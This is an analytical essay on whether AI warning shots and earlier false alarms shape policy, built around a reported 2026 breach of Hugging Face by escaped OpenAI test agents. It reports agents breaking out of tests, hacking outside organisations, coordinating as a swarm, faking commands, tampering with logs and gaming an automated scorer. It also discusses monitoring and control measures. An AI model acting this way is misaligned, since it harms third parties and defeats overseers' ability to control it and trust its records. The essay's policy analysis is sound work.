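The essay offers two explanations for the reaction to the Hugging Face breach. First, the breach made a good story, of a kind familiar from science fiction, whereas graphs of AI progress mean little to most officials. Second, the AI companies, which officials regard as authorities, said that it mattered. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that within days OpenAI was calling it "unprecedented," though some critics thought the announcement was mainly publicity.

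The author's own list includes a counterexample to the authority explanation. Anthropic itself emphatically announced the Chinese operation, yet interest faded within weeks. An official announcement may help an incident get noticed, but it evidently does not guarantee a lasting response.

The Hugging Face breach also combined features that had appeared only separately in the earlier cases. As in the Mythos escape, no human had chosen the target, and as in the attacks in Mexico, a named company had suffered real damage. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have buried the story in a long document. According to a footnote in the essay, the incident was also more serious than Anthropic's because the agents had found a previously unknown security flaw.

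Earlier warnings may also have prepared officials to take this one seriously, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. There are too few incidents to tell which of these explanations matters most.

Even people who noticed the breach disagreed about what it was a warning of. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that safety advocates feared what would happen once freely downloadable models could carry out a similar breach. Nvidia and dozens of other companies argued that defenders needed more open models, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of a downloadable Chinese model after a closed American one refused to assist. Both sides fitted the incident to a position they already held. In late July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge the breach's implications.

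### A warning shot or ordinary negligence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, thinks the breach was a major warning shot and possibly the last clear one. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that she had expected a few agents to escape separately but found hundreds working as a team, some giving up their own chance of success to help the rest. There is no scale for measuring such things, but her impression was that the incident was "more than 50%" of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover.

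More specifically, she forecasts that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. She worries that such a group could gradually take control of the company's security and its work on later models. The agents at OpenAI were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, but agents that did try to hide might leave no warning.

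Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was less surprised. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026), she calls it an open secret that developers had long expected such an incident and did not know how to prevent it. She also sees a failure of policy. The US government had begun to insist on safety tests before companies released new models, but this did not cover models that companies used only internally. No policy on advanced AI required OpenAI to tell anyone about the breach, so the public learned of it only because the two companies chose to disclose it.

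Others see a familiar kind of carelessness. Cris Thomas of the security firm Semgrep told Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, that "the AI didn't rent the servers, design the experiment, lower the guardrails" or decide to continue after the warning signs. The Stack's *As a viral post claims OpenAI fostered a secret AI civilization* stresses that a team saw forbidden internet access well before the attack and took no decisive action. WIRED notes that OpenAI had warned for years about the pace of AI but had not put long-established network protections in place.

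OpenAI's experiments partly support the critics. Repeating the hacking test with the standard instructions and software from its commercial products could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Much of the protection already existed, but OpenAI had switched it off to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

The breach can be both a result of negligence and a warning shot. Carelessness explains why people missed the signs, while Cotra is describing what the agents did once nobody stopped them. The important disagreement is over whether ordinary precautions will be enough next time. If agents cannot hide what they are doing, better monitoring and clearer authority to stop a test should catch most incidents early.

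The evidence that agents hid their actions is mixed. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Cotra's team examined, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. Most of these fakes looked like small trials and were fairly obvious. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed altered the records its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Cotra reports that agents affected parts of the investigators' own logs. Resolving this discrepancy matters because future warnings will depend on those records.

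### What changed by December 2026

By late July, OpenAI had shut down the models most involved, restricted access to them and paused some training. In an interview relayed by thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I think it is a good time to slow down" and reported that training of the company's next model, Astra, had stopped for two weeks and that a larger run remained on hold. The company also delayed Astra's release, but the model was on sale by November. OpenAI acknowledged that its research was delayed, but the pauses came too late to prevent the harm.

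The new rules are closer to what responders needed for the June alert. After the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas on 27 June they seem to have needed a reason to stop. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who must be told about odd behavior and who may restart a test.

Other companies found that they had missed similar events, so incidents had seemed rare before July partly because companies had not looked for them. Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement and found three cases in which its models had broken out of tests and hacked outside organizations. Meta disclosed a case on 6 August, and WIRED reports a similar episode involving Moonshot, a Chinese developer. OpenAI kept finding more cases of its own, including unauthorized access to government websites in Australia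 and the United States. By 30 September it had notified 100 outside organizations, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

Official inquiries followed quickly. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and 15 state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month, as Gold (2026) reports in *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate investigation with 16 questions for the company. He called it "reckless" not to have taken stronger action once researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue, according to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Democratic senators also questioned OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question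 OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

California served a subpoena around the start of October, amid reports that the Federal Trade Commission was stepping up an inquiry into several developers. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's justice department, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, had opened its own probe by early November. These inquiries can compel OpenAI to answer questions, including why the June test continued, but they do not set rules for the next test. The White House and the leading developers agreed on a safety framework that includes more internal oversight and independent audits, but it is not binding.

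OpenAI also fired three safety employees, accusing them of mishandling confidential information. Duball reports that they allegedly shared material with independent evaluators, and that one of them had been the company's contact with the investigators of the breach. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the researchers reject the company's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, experiments by Caviola and colleagues suggest that fear of blame makes people slower to speak up, and the May warning had already failed because it did not reach the right people.

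## Whether earlier false alarms will delay action on AI

Officials took the Hugging Face breach seriously, but they may not take every later warning as seriously. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem: people were starting to discount their predictions because companies kept releasing new systems and the world kept not ending. Written out as an argument, the worry has five premises:

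1. Serious danger from AI will give only ambiguous warning before it arrives.
2. Acting on the warning will be costly, and people will notice the cost.
3. Some earlier alarms will be false, or will look false.
4. Audiences will therefore trust later alarms less.
5. Their trust will not recover before the danger arrives.

If all five are true, false alarms now will delay action later.

### Ambiguous warnings and costly precautions

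OpenAI had tried to define an unmistakable sign of danger in advance. Its safety framework, which Platformer quotes, defined a "critical" level of hacking ability as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had suitable safeguards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had exploited an unknown flaw, and AI safety experts thought they had reached this level. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked about it. Because the definition said "many" systems, OpenAI could argue that the agents had not met it, so the warning was ambiguous even with a threshold written down beforehand.

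However, AI developers can run experiments that generals cannot. Israel could not replay the first week of October 1973 to see how often such a build-up led to war, but a company can run the same test on the same agents a thousand times. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. The first premise is therefore weaker for developers than for the public, which learns only what developers choose to publish.

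Whether the second premise holds depends on the precaution. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models become critically capable, but a company that slowed down alone could lose customers and its lead. A company gives up far less by monitoring a test or releasing a model in stages. The argument therefore applies mainly to pauses and strict regulation.

### What the alleged false alarms said

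Critics often begin with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam, though many people remember the company calling the model too dangerous to release. It released a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today." Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, confirms that the staff were not confident about GPT-2's risks. They expected later models to need a careful release procedure and wanted to try one out.

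The headlines dropped these qualifications. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had sent journalists an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, and reporters merged the two. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) found that most academic language researchers reacted badly, and that some thought the only reason to withhold the model was publicity. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that others thought withholding it was a smart precaution.

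OpenAI released the full model that November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far," though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. Withholding the model may have prevented some misuse, but it can explain only part of why so little was seen, because within the first six months OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The concern did have some basis. In one test, 72 percent of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from The New York Times. GPT-2 looks like a mild false alarm about a modest danger, since nobody at OpenAI had said that it would cause a catastrophe. The precaution made researchers wait nine months for the largest version.

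The open letters of 2023 concerned much greater dangers. In March, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority." Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Neither document gave a date, so humanity's survival since then does not contradict them. But as Grace pointed out about vague warnings, people also get no credit for claims that cannot be proven wrong.

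The letter's request for a pause can be judged separately, as advice. Amodei thinks slowing down "made little sense back then," because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling agents. If he is right, the request was poor advice but not a false prediction. Other proposals had the same problem. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, recommended strict controls on a class of models that it thought could threaten humanity's existence if they were badly misaligned. The class began at 10²³ computing operations, and by one estimate Meta had already released a larger model for anyone to download. Setting a rule to guard against a small chance of disaster is different from predicting one, but readers could easily mistake such a low threshold for a false alarm.

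Failed forecasts that gave a date for catastrophe are harder to find. A request on Twitter for examples turned up none that were both specific and clearly wrong, though fewer than 10,000 people saw it and many of them probably sympathized with AI safety. Hinton's 2023 forecast, that AI smarter than people would arrive in five to 20 years, cannot fail until 2043. Forecasters do push back their dates for powerful AI, but those dates are for the arrival of a technology, not for a disaster.

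In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a British campaign group, Jones (2026) lists warnings of mass unemployment and loss of control and concludes that "none of that has come to pass." He wrote this in October 2026, three months after OpenAI lost control of its agents. That incident was a small failure of the same kind as the catastrophe people had warned about.

The third premise is therefore true mainly in its weaker form. There have been few clear false alarms about AI catastrophe so far, but several hedged warnings and early proposals now look like false alarms.

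### The warnings of September 2026

Anthropic's staff gave several new warnings about AI in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit because he feared AI would wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within about ten years at 10 percent, according to Jones. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that these statements revived a debate dating to Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would eventually take control.

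Amodei's warning was unusual because it included a timeframe. He wrote that the swarm of agents behind the Hugging Face breach would have been catastrophic if it had been more capable. His "worry" was that six to twelve months later, a similar swarm might be able to seize the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

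Security experts disagreed about how plausible it was that AI agents could take over the internet. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes one who thinks persistent swarms of agents could already do "many billions" in damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Another, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, pointed out that ordinary botnets run almost free on stolen machines, while a swarm of agents needs expensive computing power. Companies can also cut off agents that depend on their commercial models. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought it nearly impossible to take over the whole internet and asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

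Her question makes the warning hard to judge. If nothing has happened by the end of the period Amodei named, March to September 2027, he could reply that he had described what agents would be able to do, and that they had not done it. He could also say that companies had taken his advice and strengthened their safeguards. Both replies might be true, but someone who had been wrong from the start could give them too.

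He also gave no probability, so nobody can say how much a quiet year should count against him. Suppose an audience is evenly divided between thinking him a careful judge and thinking he has exaggerated a danger that is close to zero. A quiet year should lower the probability that he is careful from 50 percent to 47 percent if "worry" means a 10 percent chance, but to 9 percent if it means a 90 percent chance. Listeners who thought he was making a confident prediction will therefore think he has failed badly, while those who thought he was describing a remote possibility will think almost nothing has changed.

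A fair score would separate three questions, with the answers defined before March 2027:

1. Did AI agents run a large botnet for some set period without human direction?
2. Did independent testers find that the leading agents could do so, using a sealed copy of a real network?
3. Did the companies adopt the safeguards Amodei asked for?

His claim was about ability, so the second question matters most. He was wrong about the date if the best agents clearly fail such a test in September 2027, even if the companies ignored his advice. If they pass, he was right about the danger he described, even if no attack has come. A swarm that crippled a few software suppliers would be harder to judge, because his literal claim would be false but his warning would still have been useful.

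Most people will not judge the warning this way. A short version is already replacing the original, as happened with GPT-2, and in 2027 many readers will remember only that the head of Anthropic said AI would take over the internet within a year.

### The case that it is hype

The critics' best argument is about incentives. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes the alarm over AI as an unusual kind of moral panic, a wave of public fear far greater than the actual harm. Outsiders usually start such panics about people they dislike, but here the heads of AI companies raise the alarm about their own products. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that this works as marketing, because a product that could destroy civilization must be very powerful. They think it also distracts from existing harms, such as the strain data centers put on electricity and water supplies.

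Others see a repeated sales technique. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus calls it "scare, hype, release" and notes that Amodei helped write the GPT-2 announcement seven years earlier. Marcus had already argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that freely available models could do much of what Anthropic's Mythos model could. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram relays the critics' view by comparing Anthropic to a boy who cries wolf while selling shares in the wolf.

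Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful case, because he believes Amodei is sincere. He objects that Amodei's proposals all happen to help Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, as government supervisors do inside banks. Karpf replies that banks tolerate their supervisors only because the law requires it. He adds that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the engineers they work beside would soon apply for engineering jobs themselves.

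These motives are a good reason to give a company's warning less weight. If a company would warn the public nine times in ten when a danger was real and six times in ten when it was not, its warning should still raise the odds of danger, but only by half. The motives alone don't show that there is no danger, and Karpf and Jones don't claim that they do. Jones thinks rogue AI could attack critical infrastructure, and he is angry partly because exaggeration makes such risks harder to believe.

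Another difficulty for the marketing theory is that companies more often frighten people about their rivals' products than about their own. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, encouraged fear of the alternating current sold by George Westinghouse. Anthropic's position somewhat resembles Edison's, though, because it warns about AI in general while presenting itself as the careful company to buy from.

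The theory explains the Hugging Face breach less well. Some people told Platformer's author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, that the attack was a sales pitch for OpenAI. But OpenAI had lost control of its agents for days while they broke into one of its partners, and the police became involved. OpenAI may have tried to turn the breach to its advantage afterwards, but few customers want a product that attacks other companies.

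A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than its publications are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This partly answers Karpf, because delaying a model is a bigger sacrifice than publishing an essay. But the delay is short, and a company about to sell shares also benefits from looking responsible.

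### Has trust fallen, and can it recover?

The fourth premise is central to the argument, and the evidence for it is poor. Testing it would take a survey that asked the same questions every year about whether people believed warnings from AI companies and researchers, with separate questions about the danger and about the people describing it. Neither Roose nor Jones cites such a survey. Jones writes that the public no longer knows what to believe, but the only poll he mentions found that 89 percent want AI regulated. Luccioni and LaCroix cite polls in which most Americans oppose new data centers. Neither result suggests that people have stopped caring about AI, but a single poll cannot show whether trust in warnings has risen or fallen.

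The reaction to the breach is some evidence for the premise. People who had come to see talk of AI danger as advertising explained a real attack the same way, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. But they were a few users of one social network, and they may have distrusted AI companies for other reasons, such as copyright or jobs. People were also still listening to warnings after seven years of alleged false alarms since GPT-2. The warnings of September 2026 received wide coverage, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's plan.

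Trust may also recover more easily than it would between wars. In 2023, some people who took the danger seriously feared that the year's warnings would look silly by 2028 if no catastrophe had come, just as the real danger was growing. Others replied that AI would keep improving in the meantime, giving the public new reasons to take the danger seriously. So far, events have favored the second view. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei complained that "some of the least sensible voices" rose to the top in 2023 and 2024 and made a backlash inevitable. Eight months later he was asking companies to slow down, and people took the request seriously.

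But AI's usefulness can reassure people as much as its power alarms them. Someone who has used an AI assistant every day for five years without harm has a reason to think it is safe, even if that experience is weak evidence about the next, more capable model. The revival of concern in 2026 also followed an incident that did little damage. If no milder incident precedes the next serious failure, there may be no time to regain lost trust.

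### Assumptions that can absorb any evidence

As in Israel in 1973, entrenched assumptions may matter more than false alarms. One side assumes that AI is an ordinary technology. At the same 2024 conference, the investor Sarah Guo said people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. Luccioni and LaCroix make a more scholarly argument, that "AI" is a loose name for many different products and that superintelligence may never exist. On this view, a company is responsible for each harm, and existing laws can deal with most of them.

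People on the other side assume catastrophe is near. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thinks an AI could start improving itself and overpower humanity at almost any time. Amodei is less pessimistic, but he says progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026 because AI is helping to build its successors.

Guo's comparison is weak as history. Victorian doctors worried that train travel drove people mad, and fatal accidents with overhead wires frightened New Yorkers in the 1880s, but experts did not expect either technology to end the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider because he feared it would create a black hole, and physicists explained why it would not. Many AI experts, however, are giving the warning themselves. This does not prove them right, but it makes earlier panics a poor guide.

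Each assumption can explain almost any event.

| Event | If AI is an ordinary technology | If catastrophe is near |
|---|---|---|
| Little misuse of GPT-2 | The warning was hype | The model was too weak to matter |
| The Hugging Face breach | A careless company had switched off its safeguards | Agents are escaping human control |
| Anthropic delays training | Good publicity before a share sale | Even the builders are frightened |
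| No botnet by September 2027 | The prediction failed | The safeguards worked, or the date was slightly early |

The habit is hard to notice because all eight explanations are reasonable. The Israeli conception at least had conditions that someone could check. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to name a date, which may be honest but leaves no way to test his view. People who think AI is ordinary seldom say what would change their minds either. Repeated escapes from well-guarded tests should worry them. Those who share Yudkowsky's view should be reassured if far more capable agents behave well for several years, even in tests designed to tempt them.

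### When everyone believes the warning

Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two sides competing to deploy an AI more capable than people. The winner gets a prize worth V, deploying costs an amount I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both sides lose D.

The side that deploys first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I. The side that waits can expect −(1 − π)D, because it suffers the same catastrophe without a chance at the prize. The catastrophe term is the same in both expressions, so going first is better whenever V > I/π. If the expense of deploying (I) is 1, the chance of safety (π) is one half and the harm from a catastrophe (D) is 5, each side will race for any prize (V) above 2, but the winner can expect a net loss unless the prize is above 7. Doubling the harm raises the winner's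 break-even prize to 12 but leaves the threshold for racing at 2, so both sides race at an expected loss for a wider range of prizes.

The race can speed up if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose each believes that its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 5, each will race for any prize above 1. If it means a loss of 10, each will race for any prize at all, because it thinks its rival is more likely to cause a catastrophe. In this case, greater fear of catastrophe makes both sides deploy sooner.

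Tan concludes that warning shots "will fail to deter" the AI race, a weaker claim than that they speed it up. His equations suggest that the effect depends on what people learn from the incident. If they learn only that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, two equally careful sides will race as before. If they learn that AI is harder to control, and lower their estimate of the chance that it is safe from one half to one quarter, the prize needed to make racing worthwhile doubles from 2 to 4. An incident would speed up the race if each side mainly concluded that its rival was careless.

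The model also assumes that if one side waits, the other will certainly deploy. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose whether to race at all. In that model, restraint can last if the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. So a warning that people believe may do more good before a race than during one. Companies' behavior since July 2026 doesn't fit either model neatly, because OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some training but neither stopped.

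### Where the comparison with surprise attack fails

In 1973 Israel faced governments that could decide to attack, postpone or give up. The danger from AI could come from criminals, a government, or AI agents that nobody told to attack anyone. A precaution that stops one of these may do nothing about the others, and no single leader could end the danger by changing his plans, as Sadat might have. There is also no enemy capital where a spy could learn the date of an attack, though developers can inspect their own models far more closely than Israel could inspect Egypt's army.

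There is also no single date when everyone will learn who was right about AI. When mid-May 1973 passed quietly, Israelis could agree that no war had begun. AI's abilities grow over years and its harms may arrive bit by bit, so an alarm that looks false may only be early. Precautions against AI may also have to last as long as companies keep building more capable models, whereas an army can send its reservists home once a crisis has passed.

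The largest difference is that many of the people warning about AI also build it. Marwan could only tell Israel about Egypt's plans, not cancel them, while Amodei can delay the models he warns about, at least at his own company. The public therefore has a reason to suspect Amodei that Israel never had with Elazar, who gained nothing from a stronger Egyptian army. But Amodei can also make his warnings more believable by no longer building what he says is dangerous, an option Elazar didn't have.

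## Ways to make false alarms affordable

Giving up a model is about the most expensive response a company can make to a warning, just as a full call-up is for an army. Anyone who responds to every warning that way will soon run out of money or support. Some remedies make each response cheaper, and others protect trust in the warning and the person who gave it when nothing happens.

### Taking a smaller step

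Suppose, as before, that a full call-up costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50. A partial call-up costs 0.1 and prevents a loss of 20, so it is worth ordering once the chance of attack passes 0.5 percent. Moving from a partial to a full call-up costs another 0.9 and prevents a further loss of 30, so it is worthwhile above 3 percent. A government that can order only a full call-up should wait until the chance reaches 2 percent. Adding the partial option lets it act sooner and avoid a full call-up when the chance is between 2 and 3 percent.

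But a small step may prevent too little loss to be worth taking on a weak warning. If the partial call-up prevented a loss of only 1, its threshold would be 10 percent, five times that of the full call-up.

Partial measures have a mixed record. Israel's limited call-up of February 1960 is the best example of one that worked, while Elazar's alert of the regular army on 5 October 1973 protected far too little. Short's lowest level of alert in Hawaii was worse than no alert against an air raid. His three levels prepared for different dangers, and the least demanding one prepared only for sabotage.

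People who take partial steps can also feel they have done enough, as Short did. Each alert level should therefore come with a written statement of what it does not protect against and what evidence would justify moving to the next level.

AI companies can take many small steps, such as monitoring more closely or pausing a single test. Two members of Congress have proposed a law that would require leading developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency, according to Ted Lieu's office. Throttling a model harms its users less than shutting it down, so it should need less evidence. CFO Dive reports that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Department restrict or suspend a model after finding in writing that it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk." Under that standard, a mild restriction would need as much evidence as a complete halt.

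### Giving the odds and leaving the decision to others

A forecaster who can only say yes or no has reason to keep quiet until he is nearly sure. If he gives probabilities instead, a scoring rule can reward him for honesty. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an attack as 1 and no attack as 0, so lower scores are better.

The alarms of the warning service described earlier are real 30 percent of the time. An analyst who says "30 percent" at each alarm averages a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. One who always predicts an attack averages 0.70, and one who always predicts no attack averages 0.30. The analyst who reports the true probability scores best, even though most of the alarms are false.

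An honest analyst's advantage over one who always says no nearly disappears when the danger is as rare as war. If the true chance is 1 percent, the honest analyst's average squared error is 0.0099, compared with 0.0100 for the one who always says no.

Giving a probability instead of a firm prediction can still help, because it keeps the question open. In his paper for the CIA, Davis blames some of the best-known warning failures on the pressure to make a firm prediction. In September 1962, American agencies judged that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. They did not know how badly informed Khrushchev was about the seriousness of American warnings. Estimating a one in ten chance that the weapons would be sent might have been no more accurate, but it would have given officials a reason to keep looking.

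Leaders can act on a low probability only if they know the decision is theirs. In October 1973, the estimate of "low probability" also served as a recommendation against a call-up, because nobody had said what probability would justify one. Davis thinks analysts should describe the danger and the options, and leave the choice to policymakers. He also thinks analysts should aim to limit damage rather than to predict correctly, which makes a false alarm less embarrassing.

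But he wants policymakers to take part in every stage of the analysis, including the choice of topics, so that they will feel committed to the result. This could weaken the separation he recommends, since a minister who dreads the cost of a mobilization may press the analysts to lower their estimate. Ministers could instead help choose which dangers to watch and set the threshold for acting, then let the analysts make the estimate without them.

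Separating the estimate of danger from the decision about how to respond is harder for an AI company, because the company does both and also pays for the response. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license. That would at least move part of the estimate outside the company.

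### Setting thresholds in advance

If the threshold for acting is written beforehand, people don't have to argue about it during a crisis, and someone who follows it is harder to blame if the alarm proves false. AI companies' safety frameworks set such thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its framework.

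OpenAI delayed Astra, so the threshold may have worked. It is hard to be sure, because the company cited the Hugging Face breach as another reason for its new precautions. OpenAI also wrote the threshold and judged whether its own product had reached it.

A threshold can fail by triggering the response too late. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, discusses a plan under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than he expects. Israel made a similar mistake when it relied on two days' notice. A threshold must leave enough time for the response, plus a margin for delay.

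Common thresholds could reduce the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions, because a developer that slows down falls behind much less if its rivals slow down too. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that the leading companies have fairly clear internal triggers but no shared plan for responding when one is met. In a crisis, the companies might be discussing a joint response with each other and the government for the first time.

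His remedy is a registry run by a public authority. Independent experts would write scenarios, such as one in which a model has copied itself out of a company but cannot improve itself. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing the evidence that would make them act, the actions they would take and the resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps between the plans. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if the evidence listed in its plan appeared and it did nothing.

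Mengesha borrows parts of this from older systems. International health rules set deadlines for reporting possible outbreaks, and the nuclear industry has a standard scale for classifying incidents, so countries don't have to argue about terminology in an emergency. AI incidents are harder to classify, and the registry is only a proposal.

The bond also encourages companies to file plans with triggers that will almost never be met, because they are punished for ignoring a trigger once it is met. Mengesha would reward better plans, for example with access to public computing resources, but reviewers would have to recognize an empty plan. He also warns that triggers set too low will produce false alarms, which damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards.

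OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They would agree not to train models that predict text better than the limit allows until they could monitor such models well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that this would help but that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit while being extremely capable.

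### A second opinion

A second warning service can be worth having even though it adds false alarms. Suppose the government in the earlier example adds a service of the same quality, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, and mobilizes when either raises an alarm. Over 1,000 periods, false alarms rise from 95 to about 180, but missed attacks fall from ten to two. The total cost falls from 635 units to about 330.

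If the new service merely repeats the old one's assessments, the government gains nothing. Something like this happened in 1973, when American agencies took Israel's calm as evidence that no attack was coming.

After the 1973 war, Israel tried to keep a single view from dominating its intelligence assessments. The Agranat Commission recommended stronger research staffs outside military intelligence, and military intelligence set up a small department to argue against its prevailing assessments. Neither reform kept Hamas from surprising Israel in October 2023.

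The reforms may have been worthwhile despite one surprise in fifty years, because some of the mistakes they prevented would have left no trace. But the surprise does show that producing dissent is not enough. In July 2023, a signals analyst recognized Hamas's plan and offered a good alternative to the prevailing estimate, but a colonel overruled her. Betts had warned that colleagues soon learn to discount an official devil's advocate, and evidently they can discount an unofficial dissenter too.

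Dissent might count for more if it led to action. An army could require commanders to take a cheap precaution, such as extra surveillance, whenever a qualified analyst's objection remains unresolved after, say, two days, even if they disagree with her. Some analysts would abuse the rule, so it should never trigger anything as expensive as a call-up.

Outside reviews of AI companies face the problem of independence too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed, on behalf of METR, the company's account of its own risks. Anthropic could have blocked the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could find faults in its reasoning but could not easily discover what it had left out. According to Amodei,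 Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators inside the company who have roughly the same access as employees. That access puts them in a better position to disagree with the company about the facts.

### Reviewing alarms that came to nothing

Israel had almost five months after mid-May 1973 to review why Egypt had not attacked, using the tests for an averted threat described earlier. A review might have kept Zeira from getting the credit for the absence of an attack, though it could not have proved that war was coming. His own service would have been the wrong body to conduct it, and a public version would have had to leave out much of the evidence to protect Marwan.

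The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to do something similar after their agents misbehave. Companies would log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers in charge. Investigators would ask whether the agents deceived anyone, whether they worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and check that the company's proposed fix dealt with the cause.

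METR says investigators need enough access to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, and by then the company may have moved on to another model. METR therefore suggests publishing the results of a narrower inquiry first.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was much closer to the narrow kind. According to a statement reproduced by beSpacific (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Common Dreams reports a call for a public agency to investigate AI companies. Such an agency could insist on a fuller inquiry. A bill mentioned by Ted Lieu's office would require the most advanced developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the government.

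These proposals mostly cover cases where something went wrong. To learn how often its alarms are false, a company also needs records of the alerts that staff investigated and dismissed. Without those records, it cannot tell whether an ignored alert was an unlucky exception or one of hundreds that nobody had time to read.

### Paying before the alarm

A government can estimate roughly how many false alarms to expect and set aside the money. In the earlier example, the service raises 135 alarms in 1,000 periods. If each period lasts two weeks, that is three or four alarms a year, most of them false. Provided that alarms come independently of one another, a budget for seven mobilizations would be enough in about 98 years out of 100. (The example assumes far more attacks than any real country faces, so a real budget could be smaller.)

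The government spends the same amount whether it pays before or after the alarm, but paying before has a political advantage. A minister who has already agreed to pay for seven call-ups has less reason to treat the third as a scandal, and an analyst has less reason to fear being blamed for it. This remedy is the least tested of those discussed here, and a finance ministry may see several quiet years as proof that the reserve is too large.

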